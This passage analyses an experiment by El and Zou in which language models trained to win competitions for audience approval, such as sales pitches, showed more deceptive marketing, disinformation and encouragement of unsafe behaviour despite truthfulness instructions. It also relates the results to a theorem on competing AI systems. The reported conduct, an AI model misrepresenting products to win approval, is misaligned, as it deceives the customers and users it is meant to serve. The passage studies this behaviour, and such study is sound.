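Deceptive claims increased in every row but the last, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. El and Zou also found increases in populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior for both models. Most of the absolute changes were small. The best-known figure, a 189% rise in disinformation, is the increase from 1.7% to 4.8%.

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The Llama model trained to imitate winners won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained version, and its rate of misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The Llama model trained to predict reactions as well won 55.9%, and its rate rose by 14%. Human judges agreed with the simulated audience, choosing the second model's product descriptions over the untrained version's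 56% of the time.

The experiment doesn't refute Collina and colleagues' theorem, because it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the user can judge in advance how well each system would serve her, but this audience could judge only how appealing each message was. Also, neither writer gained from a good decision by the audience, so no weighted combination of the writers' goals would match the audience's.

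Overlapping knowledge did not prevent false claims. Both sales pitches were based on the same product description, so each writer could have exposed the other's false claims. Neither had a reason to, because both were selling the same product, like the pharmacist's advisers who all want the sale. El and Zou compare models before and after training, so their results also don't separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of learning to persuade.

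A closer test of the theory would reward one model when the customer buys and another when she doesn't, then vary how much of the product evidence the models share and what the customer can check for herself. Wu and Ye's experiment with colored balls used opposed senders, but the senders were students with access to the same facts, so the experiment tested the effect of opposed aims without varying overlap.
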